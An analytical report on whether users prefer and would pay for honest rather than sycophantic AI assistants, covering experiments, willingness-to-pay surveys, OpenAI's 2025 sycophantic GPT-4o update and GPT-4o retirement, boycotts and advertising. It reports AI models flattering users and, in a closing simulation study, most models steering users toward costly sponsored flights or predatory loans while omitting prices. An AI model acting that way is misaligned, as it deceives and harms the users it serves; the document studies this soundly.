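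The type of task probably also matters. Someone who earns a bonus for a correct forecast has a reason to value facts, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister may mainly want sympathy. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study chose AI help more often for tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less often for moral ones. No experiment has tested the same set of assistants on both kinds of task, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from which assistants were compared.

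A more serious problem is that many of the less agreeable assistants weren't simply honest. An honest assistant agrees with users who are right. Naveed and Fain told their accurate persona to judge claims on their merits, but the assistants that people talked to about personal problems worked differently. The neutral assistant in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues avoided taking sides, and the researchers used a second pass to remove any remaining affirming language. Their challenging assistant looked for flaws whether or not the user had made a mistake. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the alternative to an affirming assistant was a disapproving one. According to the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and the user may have behaved well in many of them.

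Those experiments therefore probably overstate how much popularity an honest assistant would lose. If users were in the wrong in 30% of their conversations about conflicts, and being told so lowered their willingness to return by the 0.6 points measured in the live chats, an honest assistant would score about 0.2 points lower on average than one that always agreed. The 30% is invented, and people may resent criticism more when it is accurate. But an assistant that criticises only users who deserve it will annoy people less often than the experimental assistants did.

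The imagined disputes are a better test because the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the critical reply was at least defensible. People still preferred the sycophantic reply, so they do prefer agreement in the cases where honesty matters most, even if those cases are only a fraction of what people ask about.

This preference doesn't seem to fade quickly with experience. In the three-week trial, participants continued to find the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral and challenging ones, and felt better after talking to it. They even felt more understood by it over time, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. But people assigned to the less agreeable assistants didn't drop out significantly more often. They were paid to take part, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people will put up with an assistant that isn't their favourite.

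Three weeks is also often too short for people to find out that advice was bad. If an assistant encourages someone to end a friendship, they may not regret it until months later, and may never connect the regret with the assistant. The trial shows that people don't tire of agreement itself within a few weeks, but not how they would react after seeing the results of the advice.

### Do users like today's level of agreement?

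Together, the results suggest that users like roughly the amount of agreement they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this possibility, which would explain why the models in their survey have not become more sycophantic. If so, companies have little competitive reason to flatter more, but a company that flatters noticeably less is at a competitive disadvantage.

Naveed and Fain compared users' satisfaction with a default assistant, an accurate persona, and two sycophantic personas. After adjustment for differences between the groups, satisfaction was 0.64 points lower than the default for the accurate persona, 0.17 lower for the mildly sycophantic one, and 0.12 lower for the strongly sycophantic one. Satisfaction therefore peaked at the default, as expected, but each persona had only about 50 users, and the two smaller differences could easily be chance. The strongly sycophantic persona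 did slightly better than the default on respect.

The economic experiment provides much firmer evidence that people don't want more agreement than they already get, but only for tasks in which information is valuable. For personal advice, where sycophancy is most common, nobody has compared a default assistant with a more flattering one on a similar scale. Users going through a divorce, for example, might well want more support than today's assistants give. It would be premature to assure regulators or investors that assistants giving personal advice are already as agreeable as users want.

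Familiarity may also explain part of the peak. If the homeowner switches from an assistant that overstates the house's value by $20,000 to one that gives the true figure of $350,000, the owner may still subtract $20,000 out of habit and conclude that the house is worth only $330,000. The honest assistant will then seem harsher than it is until the owner learns to take its answers at face value. If so, users prefer the present level of agreement partly because they have learned to correct for it, and their resistance would fade after a company lowered it.

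The three-week trial showed no sign of such fading, since the neutral and challenging assistants didn't catch up. But the neutral assistant withheld its judgement and the challenging one objected to everything, so neither gave users an opinion they could learn to trust. A better test would use an assistant that correctly judges when to agree and is as warm in tone as the default, and would run long enough for some of the advice to have consequences.

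Until someone runs that test, the most useful figure for a seller may be the preference for the newer model. Users who didn't know which model they were using were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. A company that makes its assistant both more honest and more capable might lose some goodwill through the honesty but gain more through the capability. This would be harder with an otherwise unchanged assistant, because users would notice only that it had become less pleasant.

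## What would users pay for, and which users would pay?

The experiments described so far show which assistants people like, but not how much they would pay for them. Few studies have asked AI users this, and none seems to have published a figure for honesty itself. The closest studies look at what people would pay for a more agreeable model, answers without advertising, and accuracy.

### The price of a more agreeable model

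*PRISM-X* brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, another was trained on the whole group's earlier ratings, a third was trained on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person's own, and the last got a written description of the user.

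After each conversation, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, from nothing to $10. The researchers said they would pick one version at random and let anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it buy it at that cost. As in the coffee example earlier, the best strategy was to bid what the subscription was worth to them. Participants learned only at the end that there were no subscriptions to buy. The bids are therefore hypothetical, but people who believed the instructions had a reason to bid carefully, so they may have exaggerated less than in an ordinary survey.

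The average bid was $2.96 a week, or about $13 a month, and 18% of bids were zero. People bid 43 cents a week more for the personalised version than for the ordinary one, or $1.86 a month. They bid 33 cents a week more for the version trained on everyone's ratings than for the ordinary one, so most of the premium came from training on ratings rather than from personalisation.

That training also made the models more sycophantic. An AI grader scored the two trained versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a user rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Sycophancy could therefore account for about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25), or roughly a fifth, of the personalised version's 5.78-point lead in ratings. If bids rise in proportion to ratings, that fifth of the premium is 8 cents a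 week, or 36 cents a month. More specific replies would account for about twice as much.

This estimate is rough. The 0.50 is an average over both trained versions, and the figure for the personalised one may differ. The 2.25 is a correlation, and part of it may arise because users who like a model draw more agreement out of it. *PRISM-X* found that when users became more agreeable, the models did too in their next reply. Bids also don't follow ratings closely, since the highest-rated version got the highest bid only 72% of the time.

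Half a point is also a small change. At the same rate, an assistant that was two points less sycophantic would be worth about $1.45 a month less to its users, or 7% of a $20 subscription. That loss would be noticeable but not ruinous. For comparison, an error message partway through a conversation lowered bids by 44 cents a week, about as much as the entire premium for the personalised version.

### The price of answers without advertising

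*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans and could decline both. The plans varied randomly in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

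Each extra dollar on the price made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while removing sponsored answers made them 6.7 points more likely. Dividing the second effect by the first, before rounding, gives a value of $6.46 a month for removing sponsored answers. By the same method, keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

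Sponsored and sycophantic answers can both depart from the evidence to please somebody. But a sponsored answer pleases an advertiser, and users who would pay to keep an advertiser's views out of their advice may not pay to keep out their own. They may also pay to avoid sponsored answers just because they find advertising annoying. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, but the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat. If people mainly feared slanted advice, they would probably pay more to avoid it when discussing something important.

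The $6.46 probably overstates what people would pay. Nobody spent any money, so hypothetical bias applies, and the estimate leaves out the times when people chose neither plan. It also looks high compared with what advertisers pay per user. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe, and its advertising brings in about $3 billion a year. Even if only a tenth of those users see advertisements, that is about $2.30 a month each. If users would really pay $6.46 to avoid advertising, a company would earn more by selling them a plan without it.

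Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how they appear in AI answers. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to want this figure to be high or low.

In the same survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT on trust put Claude higher, and 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini did. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT, so trust alone does not decide which assistant people use. But Zou presents trust largely as a matter of handling sensitive information responsibly, which is different from telling users that they are wrong.

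Trust also seems to depend on experience. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but not used it. Zou points out that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. If use creates trust, a company with an honest assistant will have to get people to try it before its reputation can help much.

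### The price of accuracy

*Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest estimate of what users would pay for accurate answers. In the study, 957 women at a hospital in northern China chose between hypothetical health chatbots that were right between 60% and 100% of the time. The women would pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month for one that was always right, compared with 11.5 yuan for very practical information and 9.6 yuan for very easy wording.

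These amounts would be higher in a richer country, and the highest price offered was only 20 yuan. The fieldwork ended in February 2023, when few people had used a modern chatbot. More importantly, the researchers told the women how accurate each chatbot was, whereas a real buyer has to rely on the company's claims. Also, an accurate answer about a medicine rarely insults the person asking.

Buyers also seem to care more about features that benefit them. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable* (2022) gave more than 1,000 people in Germany similar choices. They valued AI assistants that could explain their answers but hardly cared about energy efficiency. This is encouraging for honesty, which mainly benefits the buyer. However, even a small cost cancelled out the value of explanations.

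### A trial that separates accuracy from agreement

In most conversations, users can't tell whether they like an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered experiment designed to separate these two reasons. The plan was for 800 US adults to each answer 30 multiple-choice questions, either on English and maths or on facts about social groups that people often get wrong. After each question, they would see an AI answer and give it up to five stars. They had a reason to rate carefully, because their ratings would affect the kind of AI answers they got.

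The AI agrees with participants at random. When a participant is right, it agrees 75% of the time. When a participant is wrong, it agrees 45% of the time in one group and 25% in another, but gives the correct answer about equally often in both (44% and 47%). This lets the researchers vary agreement while barely changing accuracy.

Half of the participants learn the correct answer before they rate the AI, and the other half learn it afterwards. This should help to show whether people rate agreeable answers highly because they think those answers are accurate or because they like agreement itself. Someone who wants only accuracy may give five stars to an answer that agrees with her while she still thinks it is right, but she has no reason to once she knows that she and the AI were both wrong. If participants still give extra stars for agreement at that point, they must like it for its own sake.

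The trial also measures what each person would pay for an AI that best fits the ratings they gave. Those ratings may favor flattery, so the result is not necessarily a price for honesty. To get closer to one, the researchers could compare what people who rewarded correct answers would pay with what people who rewarded agreement would pay. They scheduled the fieldwork for May 2026, and no results seem to be public yet. In another registered study, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) plan to question about 5,000 Americans on price, performance and provider, but they do not list honesty among the features.

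### When would an honest version pay for itself?

A company can get some way without a price for honesty by working out how many customers it could afford to lose. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and the company makes it more honest. A share a of subscribers leave in annoyance, and a share h agree to pay $2 more. For each original subscriber, the company gains 2h dollars and loses 20a, so the change pays only if

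h > 10a.

If each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, the company loses only $10 when one leaves, and h needs to exceed only 5a.

| Share who leave | Share who must pay $2 more | Same, if each subscriber costs $10 to serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 3% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | Impossible | 50% |

If serving costs are left out, the company cannot break even in the last row, because it would need 100% of its original subscribers to pay the extra $2 and only 90% remain. In the grocery experiment described earlier, the fair-trade label accounted for about one in eleven sales of the labelled coffee, at no extra cost to the shopper. If one in eleven subscribers would pay $2 more for honesty, the change would become unprofitable before the company lost 1% of its subscribers (or 2% with serving costs included).

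This condition is demanding, but meeting it is only one way honesty could make money. Honest advice might also keep people subscribed for longer, and AI companies have plenty of room to improve retention. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, based on card data from 174 million consumers.

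Suppose a company keeps half of its subscribers for a year. It loses about 5.6% of them each month, and the average subscriber stays for 18 months and pays $356. If honesty raised the share kept for a year to 53%, the monthly loss would fall to 5.1% and the average subscriber would pay $392. That 10% gain is the same as if every subscriber paid an extra $2 a month.

A company should therefore worry more about whether honesty keeps customers than about whether they will pay extra for it. But honesty could also drive customers away. If unwelcome answers raised the share of subscribers who cancel each month by half a percentage point, revenue per subscriber would fall by about 8%. No published experiment has followed paying subscribers long enough to show whether honesty keeps more of them than it drives away.

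The company could also offer honesty as an option and keep the assistant unchanged for everyone else. Few people would leave, so the option would only need to cover the cost of building it. At the $60 million a year assumed earlier, that would take 2.5 million buyers paying $2 a month. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so 2.5% of them would be enough. A smaller company would need a much larger share of its subscribers.

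### Who pays for assistants now

Most people who use AI assistants pay nothing. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users is a paying subscriber, counting those on business plans. Lisa says 2.9% of Americans pay for AI. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that 3% of US households pay for personal use, though sign-ups are growing.

Zou asked users whether they paid for a plan themselves or got it from an employer or school.

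| Assistant | Users who pay for it themselves | Users whose work or school pays |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% |
| Copilot | 8% | 20% |

These figures are far higher than the others, even considering that Zou surveyed only AI users. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and are probably keener on AI than most users. This is another reason to think the $6.46 is too high for the general public.

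Individual subscribers outnumber employer-paid users for most assistants, but employers spend more. Business customers supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and individuals supply less than a fifth of Anthropic's. A company that prioritizes revenue will focus most on what employers want.

### Employers and professionals

Employers have a strong reason to pay for honesty about work. Suppose an assistant praises faulty code, and a programmer whose time costs $80 an hour spends three hours finding the fault. An assistant that prevented one such loss a month would save the employer $240, twelve times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Criticism may annoy the programmer, but the employer doesn't feel that annoyance and so, in terms of the café example, gives it little weight and the later benefit nearly full weight.

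Programmers can also test an assistant's work and switch if it is poor. Zou found that Claude was people's main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, although it was the main assistant overall for only 7% of users. Programmers may have chosen Claude because it writes better code rather than for its honesty, but the finding shows that a company can win a valuable group of customers on quality without winning the mass market.

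Other professionals who answer for the result are in a similar position. An accountant who signs a set of accounts, or a doctor who prescribes a drug, can lose money or a licence over a mistake that an overly agreeable assistant failed to point out. This group is large: in Zou's survey, 80% to 84% of users in finance, healthcare, information and professional services use AI for work. But the argument that they would pay for honesty rests on their incentives, and nobody has yet measured how much they would pay.

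Not all business demand is for honesty, either. Some companies buy access to a model to build it into their own products. A bank may want a model that catches errors in its accounts, while the maker of a companionship app may want one that keeps lonely people talking. Both count as business customers, so the large business share of AI companies' revenue overstates how much customers pay for honesty.

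Employers have little stake in personal advice, so an AI company could also satisfy them with an assistant that is strict about code and agreeable about everything else.

### People who want personal advice

Practical advice accounts for 28.1% of ChatGPT requests and coding help for only 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Much of this advice is presumably about ordinary matters such as cooking or exercise, where people have little reason to resent a correction. The difficult cases are those where users want support for something they have done or are about to do.

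In those cases, honesty is hard to sell. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose an assistant for personal conversations, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Naveed and Fain found that people who discussed policy with the accurate persona were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the default. A person with a bad plan may need to become less confident, but that doesn't feel worth paying $2 a month for.

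In *PRISM-X*, one of the four conversations was about emotional wellbeing. People bid 14 cents a week more after those conversations than after conversations on a topic of their own choice, so they do value emotional support. But the premium for the trained, more sycophantic models was no larger there than elsewhere, which suggests that people aren't especially willing to pay for flattery when discussing their feelings. However, two minutes with four chatbots is very different from seeking support in a real crisis, and the study didn't vary sycophancy separately from the models' other traits.

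Some people avoid AI for personal matters altogether, and more honesty might not change that. In Zou's survey, those who declined to use it for personal advice mostly cited concern about their data. The main reason for not using it for companionship was distrust, and for coding and other work it was cost.

Many subscribers use the same assistant for work and personal matters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individuals use ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks over time. Someone who subscribes for reliable help with spreadsheets may keep paying even if the assistant gives an honest but unwelcome opinion about a quarrel, but only until a rival offers the same help with spreadsheets and more sympathy.

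### Could honesty become a premium feature?

If employers and careful professionals are the most willing to pay for honesty, companies might offer it only in their expensive plans and give everyone else a more agreeable assistant, possibly including the people who would benefit most from an honest one.

In the café example, a user who ignores the partner's interests will choose a free honest assistant if w, the weight on later benefits, is above 5/12. If honesty costs $2 extra, w has to be above 7/12. The charge deters users with weights between 5/12 and 7/12, even though honesty is actually worth $7 a month to them. Users with lower weights, who are the most likely to act on flattery, don't choose honesty at either price.

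Privacy is a partial precedent for whether users would pay for honesty. More than 80% of the users Zou surveyed were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. People who knew whether their assistant trained on their conversations had taken more steps to protect themselves than people who didn't know. That difference was twice as large as the difference associated with a one-point increase in concern on a five-point scale. People with lower incomes took slightly more steps than others. If honesty follows the same pattern, the people who miss out will mainly be those who don't realise that their assistant flatters them, and they may be well off.

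A company has good reasons not to charge for honesty. Once it has trained an honest model, using that model for everyone costs little more, whereas every bag of fair-trade coffee includes a payment to the grower. Advertising a truthful plan could also make customers wonder whether the cheaper plans are less honest. "Expert review" or a "critical feedback" mode would be easier to sell because it sounds like an extra service.

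Expensive plans could also provide more honesty unintentionally, if their stronger models happened to flatter less. So far this effect seems unlikely to be large, because the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey have become far more capable since 2024, while their sycophancy about decisions has barely changed.

In *PRISM-X*, people offered more money for the models that agreed with them more. A company that tuned its paid plans to subscribers' ratings could therefore end up selling the most flattering assistant to its best customers without intending to.

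## What did users do when companies changed their assistants?

For six months from August 2025, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT subscribers keep using GPT-4o, while everyone else got a less flattering replacement. Episodes like this show what people prefer in real use, but they are hard to interpret, because a new model differs from the old one in dozens of ways and the loudest complaints may come from only a few users.

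### The update that won its test

Before OpenAI releases an update, it runs an A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing what they do. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the April 2025 test, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and tested the best few on users. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

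The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over its staff's and released HH to everyone by Friday, April 25.

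Users started complaining right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI blamed changes to its training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

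An A/B test measures averages, so an update can win even if it drives some users away. This may be why users revolted against the version they had preferred in the test. As an invented example, suppose half of all users return on a given day. An update raises that to 51% for 99 users in every 100, and the other one leaves for good. The average still rises, to about 50.5%, so the update wins. With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time, that 1% would be five million people. Users may also have learned from the complaints that ChatGPT was calling everyone a genius, which they couldn't have learned in the test.

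The test is still the best real-world evidence that a more agreeable assistant gets more use, because OpenAI assigned versions at random and people used ChatGPT as they normally would. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI hasn't said how much more often people came back. Conlon and Schwardmann changed only how agreeable the chatbot was and found no gain in repeat use, though they tested economic decisions rather than questions people chose themselves.

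The complaints don't settle much either, because users objected to a sudden increase in flattery, which isn't the same as asking for an honest assistant. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, so nobody knows whether its critics would have left or whether the higher usage would have lasted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that included GG, the version OpenAI brought back. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Hundreds of millions of people used it, and no similar revolt forced the company to withdraw it.

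Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Blocking a launch in that case means overruling what users appear to want, which is harder when rivals are gaining users.

### A less flattering default

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI had serious reasons for the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died.

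Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and other projects, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the message told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and said the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman promised a version the same month that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

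Code Orange shows what a company under pressure believed about its users, but it is harder to tell whether that belief was correct. ChatGPT's share of app use had already been falling. Fortune (2026) cites the data firm Apptopia, which put it at 69.1% in January 2025. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, puts ChatGPT's share of daily users in the United States at 57% in August 2025 and 42% the following February. If these figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost about 1.7 points a month before GPT-5 and 2.5 points a month after it. The faster loss fits Turley's diagnosis, but Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, also released stronger models that autumn.

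ChatGPT can lose share while gaining users. Its weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million by the autumn, so GPT-5's less agreeable default did not cause a mass departure.

### How many people wanted GPT-4o back?

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The New York Times puts daily use in the hundreds of millions, so the true number could be several times higher.

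The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users couldn't. If one user in twelve was a subscriber, as is roughly true now, the share among subscribers was a little over 1%.

These users were unusually committed, and some set up their own copies of the old assistant through OpenAI's service for software developers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, about 250 a day. People wrote about the value they had built up over long use, whether the replacement was adequate, and whether OpenAI had treated them fairly. The count doesn't show how many people wrote the posts, and people content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

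Money explains why a company might listen to such a group for a while and then stop. If 300,000 subscribers would have cancelled without GPT-4o, their $20 a month came to $72 million a year, which is worth keeping but only about 0.14% of OpenAI's current revenue. To keep that revenue, the company had to maintain an old model that its own safety staff considered worse for vulnerable people, while facing five lawsuits over deaths.

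We can't conclude that 99.9% of users had chosen a more honest assistant. By January, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer in response to the protests, so many people who missed GPT-4o's manner may have found a good enough substitute. GPT-4o was also less capable. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Its admirers were therefore losing it in the conversations where they probably valued it most.

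Not everyone in the small group was asking for flattery. GPT-4o was warm as well as agreeable, and someone who misses a model's company may not care whether it endorses their plans. The episode is good evidence that a minority of users will campaign for a model they are attached to. Users could become attached to an honest assistant in the same way, but no honest assistant has prompted a comparable campaign so far.

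### Do people use the personality settings?

OpenAI now lets users choose how ChatGPT talks to them, with styles such as "friendly", "quirky" and "candid" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In principle this settles the argument about how agreeable ChatGPT should be, because people who want criticism can ask for it. Their choices would also be good evidence of what users prefer, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people choose each style.

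The closest evidence comes from a different menu, the one for choosing a model. Before GPT-5, subscribers who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to select one themselves. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. According to Altman's figures, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), daily use of reasoning models then rose from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, and from under 1% to 7% among free users. Most of the people who ended up using these models had not been picking them from the menu, even though the models gave better answers with nothing in them to resent.

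If 7% of subscribers chose a candid setting, the other 93% would keep the company's default. Those who chose it would mostly be people who already welcome criticism. An honest default would reach far more users than an honest option, and few of the users it annoyed would bother to change it. But they might use a rival's app instead, which is what Turley feared.

"Candid" may also be less honest than its name suggests. OpenAI presents its settings as styles and tones, and an assistant can endorse a bad plan in a blunt tone.

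### Leaving ChatGPT on principle

In 2026, apparently for the first time, many people stopped using an AI assistant for ethical reasons. A campaign called QuitGPT began after news that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Trump. It grew at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government dropped Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which Altman said contained the same limits.

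*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower that American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. Its one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's downloads rose by 51%, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

Use of ChatGPT changed much less. Its number of daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday but was soon only 2% below the previous week's, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. App rankings exaggerate such shifts because they count new downloads, and nearly everyone who wanted ChatGPT already had it. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

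The organisers give larger numbers. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the nonprofit Psst.org, they say that 4.5 million people have joined through social media and a petition, and estimate that the campaign directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org didn't verify either figure. 200,000 cancellations would be 0.2% of 100 million subscribers, a total that ChatGPT has since passed. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still running in June.

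Honesty was at most a minor motive for the QuitGPT campaign. Its organisers say they will stop when OpenAI's executives end their political donations and the company refuses to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign's website lists sycophancy, emotional dependence and advertising as further reasons to leave, after the donations. It also recommends Claude and Gemini as better than ChatGPT, without claiming that either is more truthful. The campaign shows that some users will punish a company for conduct that makes the news, as theories of activist pressure predict.

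Claude's growth has other explanations. According to card data in The New Consumer (2026), its consumer revenue turned sharply upward around the end of 2025, before the boycott. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January and February, and lists new coding and office tools among the causes. TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Gains Momentum Amid Feud with DOD* reports from the same card data that OpenAI was still adding paying subscribers quickly.

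### Did the switch last?

Boycotts of ordinary goods tend to fade. In 2020, after the head of Goya Foods praised President Trump, opponents called for a boycott and supporters bought more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% overall, but the increase was gone within three weeks. Americans also boycotted French wine when France opposed the invasion of Iraq. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2009) estimates that US sales fell by 26% at the worst point and by 13% over about six months, although other economists have attributed the drop to the usual seasonal pattern.

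Switching assistants could last longer than switching brands of beans, because a subscription renews automatically while a shopper chooses beans every week. Evidence about Claude suggests this. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of paying Claude consumers in the United States rose about 75% between January and June, and kept rising after the spike in March.

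YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, using their emailed receipts. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, against 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude. Among the 2,439 people who started with both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. (The method misses some cancellations, so the comparisons are more reliable than the levels.)

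These people had chosen to pay for Claude before the boycott, and may already have been moving away from ChatGPT. They were only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel, so even if Claude caused the whole 7.9-point gap, ChatGPT would have lost fewer than one in 200 of its subscribers there as a result. Three months after the boycott's peak, ChatGPT was still by far the most common main assistant among the users Zou surveyed.

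Many people add a second assistant rather than replace their first. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% deliberately used different ones for different tasks. This gives a company selling an honest assistant an easier way to win users than a boycott of its competitors. Someone can use a strict assistant for contracts and a sympathetic one for quarrels, although they will then still be flattered about their quarrels, where flattery does the most harm.

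### What has advertising done?

OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, and Anthropic mocked the decision in commercials during the Super Bowl. The commercials were about as close as a big AI company has come to selling honest advice to a mass audience, since the obvious worry about an assistant with sponsors is that it will favor them over its users.

*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude rose from 42nd in Apple's app store before the Super Bowl commercials into the top ten afterwards. That is encouraging, but almost any app would gain downloads from a Super Bowl commercial, and Claude's new office tools were attracting attention in the same weeks.

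There is no sign that advertising drove large numbers of users away from ChatGPT. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users in June, when its market share first fell below 50% and Gemini was gaining. Survey respondents valued avoiding sponsored answers at several dollars a month, but few seem to have acted on that preference. A proper test would compare similar users with and without advertisements. OpenAI could easily run such a test but has not published one.

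Advertising could also change the advice itself. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid the company a commission. When each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper but otherwise equal one, 18 of the 23 chose the sponsored flight more than half the time.

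| Model | How often it recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. They rarely made false claims about flights, but some praised the sponsored one highly or left out its price. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored lender 71% of the time to users with money troubles who might have been better off without a predatory loan.

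These are simulations and don't describe ChatGPT's actual advertisements. A company avoids this particular problem if it displays advertisements beside an answer and tells the model nothing about them. But in the experiment, one sentence of instructions was enough to make most models act against the customer's interests. Newer models may be less susceptible.

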